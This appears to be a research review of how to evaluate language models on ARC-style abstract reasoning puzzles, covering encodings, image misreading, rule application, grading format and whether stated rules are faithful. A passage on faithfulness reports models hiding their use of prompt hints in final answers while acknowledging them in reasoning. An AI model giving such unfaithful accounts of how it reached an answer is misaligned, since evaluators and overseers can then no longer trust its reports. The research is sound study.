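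The best evidence against the idea that symbols are difficult in themselves comes from a different kind of puzzle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used *digit matrices*, small tables of digits with one entry for the solver to work out. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and people's from 71.5% to 70.4%. The comparison left out problems in which digits go up or down, since symbols have no order. Other researchers had invented these puzzles only recently, so the models had little chance to get used to them in digits.

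This makes overfitting more plausible, but a matrix with nine short entries is much easier to keep track of than an ARC grid with hundreds of cells. A better test would use newly written ARC tasks in both encodings. But if GPT-5.2 still lost 14 points on tasks it couldn't have been trained on, we couldn't tell whether it was used to the format or just bad with symbols. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for red and 2 for green, would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the same tokens but remove the usual pairing of colours and numbers.

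### Models that already know the colours

There is more direct evidence that models have learned about ARC in training. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) quotes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one task: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both pairings match ARC's colour scheme, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model is unlikely to have learned them from a more general convention. In the standard terminal codes for coloured text, for instance, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

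ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model, and that the model can recognise the format from arrays of digits alone. It believes this knowledge helps models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it isn't sure how much, and it can't tell whether developers trained for the tests on purpose. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't stop this knowledge from helping if those tasks closely resemble the public ones.

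One quotation can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that knowledge of ARC may sometimes steer a model towards the intended rule. A model that treats 3 as green is less likely to rely on 3 being larger than 2, and symbols would remove this help. GPT-5.2's drop could therefore come partly from losing a more humanlike reading of the grids, rather than from losing numerical shortcuts. Even then, its score with digits would overstate how well it handles an unfamiliar format.

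### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Researchers had already argued about a very similar drop in letter-string puzzles like Hofstadter's, in which abc changes to abd. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles.

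Critics responded with what *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls *counterfactual tasks*, which keep the reasoning the same but change the usual conditions. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that relies on familiar conditions should do worse on the changed one. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 problems in a scrambled alphabet beginning x y l k w b f z. Some changes moved a letter two places along instead of one, as when x y l k becomes x y l b. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six problem types, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the ordinary versions. Hodel and West attributed GPT-3's earlier success to similar puzzles in its training data.

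Lewis and Mitchell then tested alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. The models' accuracy fell as the alphabets changed, most with symbols, while people's stayed fairly steady. The contrast was weaker on harder problems because people did badly too.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the errors came from difficulty with counting. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and reached roughly human accuracy. It did equally well with a second, previously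 unpublished scrambled alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. To find the letter after b, one only has to look at what comes next in the alphabet provided. GPT-4 could do this, since it named the next letter correctly every time when asked directly. They also object that converting letters to positions turns the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9, so the code let GPT-4 avoid the unfamiliar encoding.

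Naming one letter is easier than keeping track of several while working out a rule, so passing the direct check doesn't mean that the model can handle the alphabet within a puzzle. But the comparison by Webb and colleagues changed more than whether GPT-4 could count with code. Without code, they told it to give only the answer, while with code it wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped by itself. GPT-4's errors on one type of problem that skipped a letter do favour their explanation. It got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the gap.

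Graders marked some defensible answers wrong. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code (46%) followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found the same for 39% of people's errors and 22% of GPT-4's without code. So in some of its errors with an unfamiliar alphabet, GPT-4 had found a pattern other than the intended one, and this was more common with code.

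The best current models have nearly closed the gap. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each with one scrambled alphabet. The second column covers the problems that skip a letter, on which people averaged 51.5% in the study by Webb and colleagues.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
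| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4's result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't apply these rules to an unfamiliar alphabet, although the problem set has been public for more than two years and may now be familiar to the model. The result also doesn't explain why GPT-3 and GPT-4 struggled.

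The low scores also need careful interpretation. When asked to repair a faulty sequence that skips letters, Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. Long and colleagues suggest that models may find it hard to spot and repair such faults, but the researchers graded only the final answers. In the earlier study, GPT-4 with code got all ten problems of this type wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. The newer models may also be following alternative rules.

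### Pictures instead of text

Replacing digits with pictures makes the tasks much harder for models. Without Python, o3 at medium effort got 77.1% of ConceptARC grids right from digits but only 5.6% from pictures. This was in large part because it misread the pictures. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that models did worse on ARC when given images. Images conveyed the overall layout well, but the models had trouble with exact cells.

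The rules are more informative than the scores here. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report make it possible to work out how many of o3's rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended:

| o3 setting | Unintended share, digits | Unintended share, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 28% | 13% |
| Medium effort | 34% | 16% |
| Low effort with Python | 37% | 21% |
| Medium effort with Python | 33% | 32% |

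Without Python, o3's fitting rules were about half as likely to be unintended when it saw pictures instead of digits, as we would expect if digits encourage shortcuts. With Python at medium effort, the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because o3 often used image-processing code, which can turn a picture into a table of numbers.

These percentages are based on different sets of tasks, though. Without Python, o3 found a fitting rule for only 174 of the 480 test inputs when given pictures, compared with 356 or 398 when given digits. Those 174 may have been easier, with fewer tempting alternative rules. It would be fairer to compare only the inputs for which o3 found a fitting rule in both versions.

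A simpler experiment avoids part of this problem because its questions have no right answer. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, showed three models photographs of toy objects or described the same objects in words. In one of their three tasks, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to say what a yellow cube is. The examples equally support calling it a dax, based on its shape, or a fep, based on its colour.

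Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini all generalised differently from pictures than from text. They usually favoured shape, as people do from an early age, and pictures mostly strengthened this preference. But when the task was to pick the odd one out, Claude relied on shape more with text than with pictures. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

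The models also gave more weight to colour when the description put colour first, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube", than when shape came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, since people often mention the most useful feature first. A photograph shows every feature at once, so it has no order to use as a hint.

The study is small and uses older models, and toys described in English are quite different from grids of digits. But it shows that changing the encoding can change which of several fitting rules a model prefers, even when the facts stay the same. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* works on each task separately through text, images and code because the three tend to produce different candidate answers.

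The encoding can also affect how a model interprets an object's purpose. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared ways of presenting the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games. When the model received a long text list of the cells and their coordinates, it mistook a gauge of the remaining moves for decoration, and its description of the screens scored 3 out of 28. When it received a picture and a short text describing how the objects were arranged, it scored 25.

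## Wrong answers from a model that has the intended rule

A model that has worked out the intended rule can still give an answer that is marked wrong. It may misread the grid, make a mistake in applying the rule, or write its answer in a layout that the grading program doesn't accept. A model that misreads pictures will do much better on the same tasks when it receives the grids as digits. Mistakes in applying the rule persist with digits, and should become more common as the answer gets larger. Format errors disappear when a person rather than a program grades the answer.

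In the ConceptARC study, wrong answers from a model that had the intended rule were rare for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models received digits, but common when they received pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 gave many such answers with both kinds of input.

### Misreading the picture

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, o3, Claude and Gemini all stated the intended rule for a picture more often than they produced the right grid. With Python and a medium reasoning budget, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the inputs and got 29.2% of the grids right. The figures were 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini.

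These gaps understate how often a model had the rule and still lost the mark, because some of the right grids came with other rules. Converting the published percentages into counts gives a clearer picture:

| | Intended rules, digits | Share with a right grid | Intended rules, pictures | Share with a right grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 275 | 96% | 192 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 276 | 77% | 69 | 28% |
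| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 221 | 95% | 113 | 19% |

o3 found the intended rule but produced a wrong grid on 94 inputs, about a fifth of the test. The models also found the intended rule less often when tasks were shown as pictures, so pictures made them worse at both finding the rule and applying it.

Beger and colleagues checked the models' answers for visual errors, such as a grid of the wrong size, an object slightly out of place, or a colour matched to the wrong digit. Of the answers they could classify, 49% of o3's, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's had such errors. Assuming that none of o3's correct grids had one, about seven in ten of its wrong grids did.

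The raters also judged that more than 93% of each model's output grids matched its stated rule. This seems odd, given how often models stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid. The raters presumably counted a grid as a match if the model had correctly applied its rule to an input it had misread.

Python mostly helped o3 get every cell of the output grid right. Without Python, o3 at medium effort stated the intended rule for 146 inputs but got the right grid for only 15 of them. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 192 inputs and got the right grid for 98 of them. Extra reasoning without Python made no real difference.

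Misreading a picture can also make a model seem to prefer an unintended rule. Suppose the intended rule is that shapes touching the edge of the grid turn red, and all of those shapes are also the large ones. If the model mistakenly detects a gap between one of them and the edge, the intended rule no longer fits its reading of the grid, and the model may settle on "large shapes turn red". A rater would call this rule unintended, although the model might have found the intended one if it had read the grid correctly. This may explain some of the unintended rules that o3 gave for pictures.

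### Separating seeing from reasoning

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models do badly on ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misread the pictures. In their experiment, a model first describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description can't reveal what the pictures have in common. The model then solves the puzzle with these descriptions added.

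| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO, sorting drawings into two groups | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE, working out which objects activate a board | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the researchers also had GPT-4o write the descriptions and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 do the reasoning. This pair scored 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored alone.

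They then read the models' reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, 39 of the 44 failures began with a misread picture, four with a wrong rule, and one with a correct rule applied incorrectly.

This way of counting exaggerates the role of misreading, because a model that misread the picture might have failed later anyway. When GPT-4o had the descriptions, failures from misreading fell by 15, but it solved only 7 more tasks, and failures in finding or applying the rule rose by 8. So GPT-4o still failed about half of the tasks it no longer misread.

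The descriptions may also do some of the solver's work. Wang and colleagues told the model to pay attention to things like objects, colours and shapes, and Chollet counted dividing a grid into objects among the priors that ARC relies on. Besides, GPT-4o got only 14.6% of ConceptARC grids right from digits, where there is no picture to misread, while o3 got 77.1%. Misreading pictures can't explain that gap. (Wang and colleagues could reply that objects are hard to spot in rows of digits too, as people find when they try.)

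*Think Visually, Reason Textually* had each model write a rule after seeing the demonstrations as pictures, then apply that rule to grids shown as text or as pictures, with nothing else changed. On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.5% with text grids and 25.0% with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 38.75% to 23.75%, and GPT-4o from 13.5% to 6.25%. This is the most direct evidence that a model can have a usable rule and still get the answer wrong because it sees the grid as a picture.

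In the same experiment, models scored 3 to 3.5 percentage points higher with rules written from pictures than with rules written from text. That seems to conflict with the results on ConceptARC, where models produced fewer intended rules from pictures. But here the models received the demonstrations again as text when they applied the rule, so they could have corrected a rule based on a misread picture.

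Bongard problems, a much older kind of puzzle, show two groups of drawings and ask what distinguishes them. The solver doesn't have to produce a grid, so a failure can't be a copying error. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk tested eight models, which struggled with the classic drawings but had some success with real-world photographs. The researchers then made new problems that express the classic concepts in photographs. They concluded that the unfamiliar style of the drawings didn't explain the failures, and that the models had general limits in abstract visual reasoning.

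Beger and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models have more trouble with vision than with reasoning. Małkiński and colleagues don't put it that way, and "abstract visual reasoning" could cover both. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) is more useful for separating vision from reasoning because it tests models both on finding the rule and on classifying drawings when they already have it. A model that fails the second test must have misread the drawings or misapplied the rule. But some Bongard problems require the solver to notice a new kind of feature, such as the "neck" of a shape, and it's hard to say whether that is seeing or reasoning.

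### How well newer models read a grid

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, removed the rule altogether. A model sees a coloured grid and a list that pairs colours with numbers, and has to write out the grid as numbers. With three colours, the share of grids that two models copied without a mistake was:

| Grid size | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 97.3% | 99.0% |
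| 9 by 9 | 0% | 97.3% |
| 12 by 12 | 0% | 69.7% |
| 20 by 20 | 0% | 0% |

The median grid in ARC is about 9 by 10, so GPT-5-mini would probably misread most ARC grids. Gemini 3 Flash could read a typical grid but not a large one, although it got 88% of the cells right at 20 by 20.

The researchers also examined the image encoders of two smaller open models, the parts that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model to use. A small network trained on the encoders' output recovered every cell of a 32 by 32 grid. But one of the full models, Qwen3-VL-8B, got only 35% of cells right on a 12 by 12 grid, about what it would get by guessing among three colours. So the encoder captures the detail, but the model loses it before answering. Zhang and colleagues call this "digital agnosia", after a condition in which people can see things but not recognise them. "Misreading" is therefore a loose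 term for these errors, which arise partly after the encoding step.

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to copy fifteen black-and-white grids of 15 by 15 cells without using code. The models got 84% to 91% of the cells right when the picture showed them as typed dots and hash signs, but only 66% to 73% when it showed plain squares. Leaving every cell empty would have scored about 73%.

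On three of the grids, Levental also printed a 0 or 1 inside each cell. Claude and Gemini then found the black cells far more reliably, while ChatGPT improved much less. These models seem to be much better at reading text in a picture than at locating shapes. The test is small, and all three companies have since released newer models that may do better.

Pictures can still help a model find a rule. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 some tasks as images, and these runs produced the only correct candidate for at least six of the 167 public test inputs. Slightly distorted images worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact images led the models to go through the grid cell by cell. The prompt was otherwise similar to the text version, so it may also have included the grids as digits, and the models may not have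 needed to read every cell from the image.

### Carrying out the rule

A model that reads the input perfectly still has to write out every cell of the answer. If it gets each cell right with probability q, and mistakes are independent, it gets all n cells of a grid right with probability q^n. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, the chance of a fully correct answer is 99.5% for a row of five cells, 67% for a 20 by 20 grid and 41% for a 30 by 30 grid.

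Real mistakes tend to cluster, so grid size has a weaker effect than it would if mistakes were independent. Gemini 3 Flash got 99.2% of cells right on the 12 by 12 grids in *Grid2Matrix*. With independent mistakes, only 31% of those grids would have been perfect, but 70% were. Long answers are still a recognised problem for ARC solvers. *DiARC* (2026) gives them as one reason for training models to tell good grids from bad ones as well as to generate grids.

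In ConceptARC, o3 did far worse on "clean up" tasks, which have large answers, than on "count" tasks, while people did better on "clean up". Beger and colleagues see this as an effect of answer size.

Size is probably only part of the explanation, since models also gave many unintended rules for "clean up" tasks. With pictures, o3 again did better on "count" (53%) than on "clean up" (23%), but Claude got four of the 30 "clean up" grids right and none of the 30 "count" grids. This may be because a short answer doesn't help a model that can't count the shapes in the picture.

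People also had an easier job on "clean up". Some of their rules mentioned a "Copy button", which Beger and colleagues explain was part of the editor. If the button copied the input grid into the answer, people only had to fix the stray cells, while o3 had to write out the whole grid.

Wrong grids that came with the intended rule are better evidence of slips. Claude, working from digits with Python, produced 64. Accepting other layouts would have made at most 20 of these correct, so at least 44, or 9% of the test, were wrong for some other reason. o3 produced 11, or 2%, and none were format errors. So on easy tasks given as digits, a strong model from 2025 rarely failed to carry out a rule it had stated.

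Slips are harder to identify from the grid alone. LeGris and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 task in which the solver has to place four copies of the input in a square, each rotated a quarter turn further than the last. Some people placed four copies without rotating them. They may have forgotten the rotation or never noticed it. The researchers could reproduce some of the human errors on the training tasks with a program, and about 12% of those errors left out at least one step of the rule in this way. They had already filtered the data to favour errors of understanding over slips, so they at least suspected that most of these people had the wrong rule.

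An experiment can remove doubt about whether a model has the intended rule by giving it the rule. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this outside ARC. The model receives a dictionary of numbers and, at each turn, instructions on which entries to look up and add to a running total. It doesn't need to plan or know anything, so its mistakes must come from carrying out the steps. An equivalent ARC experiment would give the model the designer's rule in words and the test input as digits.

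Another option is to have a program apply the rule. The solver that Chen and colleagues built for ARCANA has a language model turn its rule into code, because rules in words are often ambiguous or inconsistent. They concede that some ARCANA rules are difficult to write as code. Ambiguous wording also affects the ConceptARC labels, because a rater may recognise the intended rule in a vague sentence and fill in details that the model never worked out. Those missing details could explain some of the wrong grids that look like slips.

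### Answers in the wrong layout

Beger and colleagues followed ARC Prize in accepting a grid only if it was in the requested format. Some models put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas or slashes, and lost the mark for it. The researchers then went through these answers and checked whether the grid itself was right:

| Model, digit input | Original score | With other layouts accepted |
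|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort with Python | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| o4-mini, low effort with Python | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 77.1% |

When the grading program is less strict about format, Claude without Python moves from six points behind Gemini to more than six points ahead. That almost reaches the human score of 73%. Beger and colleagues conclude that format has little effect on their overall results, which is true of most settings, and scores with pictures didn't change at all for these models.

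One group of rejected answers looks like misgrading. When the tasks were shown as pictures, some models described the output grid in words, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. The prompt for pictures included the sentence "You may describe the final grid through natural language", followed by a grid of digits as an example, so a model could reasonably have thought it was allowed to answer in words. The researchers report only that there were few such cases.

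Builders of solvers can avoid the problem by leaving the answer's layout up to the model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* does this in its prompt and uses software to look for a grid in the model's output. According to the paper, this makes the answers messier but leads the model to consider a wider range of rules.

### Is applying the rule part of the ability?

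Psychologists and philosophers have long worried about tests that demand more than the ability they are meant to measure. Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines are fair only if both work under similar constraints. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, found that extra demands lower language models' scores, especially those of smaller models. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, consider it a bias to infer that a model lacks an ability because it failed, without first checking for such demands.

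ARC leaves out language to be fair to people, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also asks whether this makes it unfair to language models. This complaint is less convincing now that the best models score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but it could still apply to weaker models and to tests that use pictures.

However, one can argue that ARC asks for a grid because applying a rule is part of understanding it. A model can easily write "remove the noise", but if it can't tell which cells are noise, it hasn't understood much. A written rule is also weak evidence by itself, since models often give answers that contradict a program they wrote for the same task.

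Whether to excuse a wrong answer depends on which demand of the test caused it. Separating rows with slashes doesn't show a lack of abstract reasoning, so an evaluator should accept those answers. A low score with pictures suggests that a model may struggle to read charts or screens, but it is weak evidence of poor abstraction if the same model solves the same tasks from digits. The case for excusing slips is weaker, because keeping track of a rule while applying it to a new grid is much of what the test requires.

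An evaluator who gives credit for a wrong grid when the rule behind it was the intended one should also deny credit for a right grid that came from a different rule. For o3 with Python, grading this way lowers the score with digits from 76% to 57% and raises the score with pictures from 29% to 40%, which shrinks the gap from 46 percentage points to 17. The same correction isn't possible for people because their rules for wrong grids are missing. People had a right grid and a clearly intended rule on about 54% of attempts, so their corrected score would be at least that high.

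## How to find out which rule a model used

To correct a score in this way, an evaluator needs to know which rule the model used, and can't tell from the answer grid alone. The evaluator can ask the model to state its rule in words or as a program. They can also infer the rule from the model's mistakes, or from its answers to test inputs on which different rules give different grids.

### Asking for the rule in words

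The evaluator can ask the model for its rule and its output grid in one reply, then have a person label the rule as intended, unintended or incorrect, as the ConceptARC study did.

To measure how reliable such labels are, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* had four annotators label the same 192 rules. On average, two of them agreed on 84.8%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, since there are only a few labels and more than half of the rules are intended. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

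κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by assigning labels at random in their usual proportions. Here the average kappa was 0.70. Working backwards, random labeling would have produced agreement on about 49% of the rules, and the annotators' agreement was 70% of the way from there to 100%. These labels are good enough to compare models that differ by ten or twenty percentage points, but not to settle a disagreement about one rule.

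The models themselves were less consistent than the annotators. When the researchers ran 48 inputs three times, using digits and no Python, the labels for the other two models varied about as much as o3's:

| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mark in all three runs | 81.3% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Same rule label in all three runs | 54.3% | 54.2% | 56.4% |
| Same rule label in two runs, on average | 68.1% | 66.0% | 70.9% |

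Noisy labels can't explain all of this. If a model had repeated the same rule every time and annotators had labelled each copy separately, two labels would have matched about 85% of the time. The models must therefore have changed their rules between runs. For o3, the mark changed much less between runs than the label did, so it often got the same result with a different kind of rule. A written rule is evidence about one run, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model usually does needs rules from several runs.

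*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain its decision can influence that decision. An evaluator can check for this by running the same tasks without asking for an explanation and comparing the scores.

People don't always explain their answers well either. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 of their 482 original participants for giving empty or meaningless explanations, such as "Nice". The human rules in the later ConceptARC study therefore come from people who had shown some willingness to explain their answers, but the raters still couldn't classify almost a fifth of those rules.

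### Checking the rule against the grid

The next step is to apply the stated rule to the test input by hand and see whether it produces the grid the model submitted. In the ConceptARC study, when models received the grids as digits and could use Python, the stated rule produced the submitted grid for 98.1% of o3's answers, 92.4% of Claude's and 94.5% of Gemini's. These figures leave out answers with an unclear rule or an unreadable grid.

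If a model's stated rule doesn't produce its grid, the model either misapplied the rule or used another one. If the rule does produce the grid, that is weaker evidence that the model used it, since many rules can lead to the same grid. In the toy task from ARC Prize's guide, a model could add up the cells, get 8, and fill the grid with 8s, but state its rule as "fill the grid with the one colour present". The rule and the grid would match, although the model never used the rule. The prompt asked for the rule before the grid, but a reasoning model works on the problem before it writes either, so the order doesn't show which it found first.

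Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They often test this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its explanation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them.

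*Lie to Me* (2026) compared what models write while reasoning with what they write in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These are rough counts based on keywords, but the gap is very large. It matters here because the ConceptARC rules were part of the models' final answers, not their reasoning. Evaluators should also read the reasoning where a developer makes it available.

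Hints are an imperfect comparison, though. Training may have taught a model to hide its use of a leaked answer, but I see no obvious reason it would teach a model to hide a rule about colour numbers, and o3 and Gemini included such rules in their explanations. So when a model's explanation gives an unintended rule, I think the model probably used it. I am less sure when the explanation gives the intended rule, because the model could have found the grid another way and then described it as a person would. If that happens often, the ConceptARC study underestimates how often models rely on unintended rules.

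There is also evidence that explanations are useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict another's behaviour with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised the predictor's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of its wrong predictions. So explanations contain information about how a model decides, but most of the prediction errors remain.

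*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) used a stricter test. It asked people and vision-language models how much of an object has to change colour before they would call it the new colour, then checked whether their answers about pictures followed the threshold they had stated. The models did not follow their own thresholds, whereas people generally did.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule learning in text games. Models that were better at stating the rules tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was weaker than among people (0.54 compared with 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A model may succeed by reusing examples it has seen, without working out the rule.

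Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so all of these tests have to infer it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For ARC, the most useful test is whether the stated rule predicts the model's output on the next grid.

### Asking for a program

A rule written in words is awkward to test on hundreds of grids because a person has to interpret it each time. A program does the same thing on every run, so the evaluator asks the model for code that turns any input into its output. The evaluator runs the code on the demonstrations to catch incorrect rules. A program can fit every demonstration and still fail on new inputs, so the evaluator tests it on those too.

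In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues got their new inputs by taking about 250 ready-made examples of each task and drawing 50 more from a *generator*, a program that produces new examples. They checked their reference programs against the same kinds of examples. For six of the 400 tasks, none of the existing programs passed, so they wrote new ones by hand.

Chen and colleagues found that some rules are hard to express as code, such as those in ARCANA's animal tasks, where the solver has to recognise a cat or a duck from how its parts connect, whatever its size or orientation. A failed program for such a task is weak evidence of whether the model recognised the animal.

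A more serious problem is that a model may write a program that follows one rule and draw its grid using another. *PotARCin* asked for the program and the grid in separate conversations, and when a model's grid was wrong, its program was often correct. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking for both in one conversation, but the model could then use the program to produce the grid, which changes what the test measures.

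*PotARCin* also includes tests that don't require code. In one, the model sees five new input-output pairs and must judge whether each follows the rule. A model that guesses gets all five right only one time in 32. The wrong pairs are near misses that can each expose a different misunderstanding. Some contain a wrong answer that a person gave, some come from a program with a step removed, and some have one object in a different colour.

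The models got 63% to 89% of the ordinary grids right, but they passed all five *PotARCin* tests, including the program, on 21% to 58% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Some drop is expected because a model has to pass every test. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks were the same in both.

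### Choosing inputs on which the rules disagree

Suppose an unintended rule gives the right grid on a fraction p of the test inputs a designer might draw. If the designer draws k inputs independently, the rule gives the right grid on all of them with probability p^k.

| The rule is right on | Passes 3 inputs | Passes 10 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
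| 80% of inputs | 51.2% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 95% of inputs | 85.7% | 59.9% | 59 |

ConceptARC's three test inputs per task catch most rules that are right half the time, but they usually miss a rule that is right 95% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, but designers can easily repeat the same coincidence across inputs without noticing. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claude's density rule for finding the shape at the bottom of a pile would also have worked on the task's other test inputs. For those inputs p is 1, so adding thirty more of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the rule. One grid with a hollow frame lying on a solid square would have been enough to expose it.

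A second assumption is that the solver uses the same rule each time. The ConceptARC models received each test input in a new conversation, so three right grids could come from three different rules. People saw only one test input per task, so we can't tell from their results whether they would have solved all three. The image-based network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* solved 47.1% of ConceptARC's test inputs on the first attempt but all three inputs on only 23.8% of tasks, according to Deliège and colleagues. If its successes had been independent, it would have solved all three on about 10% of tasks, so its successes were partly clustered by task, as Qwen3.5-27B's were in *ConceptARC at Scale*.

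Designing one input that separates the possible rules is usually better than drawing many inputs at random. The evaluator lists the rules that fit the demonstrations, looks for a feature they treat differently, and builds a grid that changes this feature but otherwise resembles the demonstrations. Applying each rule to the grid gives the answer to expect from a model that uses it. For example, replacing digits with symbols separates rules about colours from rules about numbers.

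Software can partly check whether a task's examples identify a single rule. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes 12,000 artificial rules whose tasks had to pass such a check. Each task's examples had to distinguish its rule from a shortlist of similar rules, and from versions of the rule's program with one element changed. But the check covers only those alternatives, and nobody tested whether a person or a model could work out the rules. The tasks also share features that a model could exploit. For example, every input has exactly six colours, and most outputs are smaller than their inputs.

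An evaluator who designs inputs by hand faces the same limit. A separating input can show that a model doesn't follow the designer's rule, or that its output matches one of the listed rival rules, but a rule that nobody thought of may produce the same output.

### Studying the mistakes

A wrong grid is often better evidence of which rule a model used than a right one, because fewer sensible rules lead to it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, used mistakes to compare models with children and adults. They wrote 16 small puzzles with one demonstration each and gave them to visitors aged 3 to 76 at a science museum in Amsterdam. After exclusions, 144 people and 26 models remained for the eight easier puzzles, and 88 people and 20 models for the eight harder ones.

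Two raters sorted the wrong answers into four groups without knowing whether a person or a model had given them:

| Type of error | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Copy | Repeats all or most of a grid from the puzzle |
| Matrix | Combines the given grids cell by cell, for example by keeping every coloured cell from all of them |
| Concept | Applies the right idea but with a slip, such as a wrong colour |
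| Other | Fits none of these descriptions |

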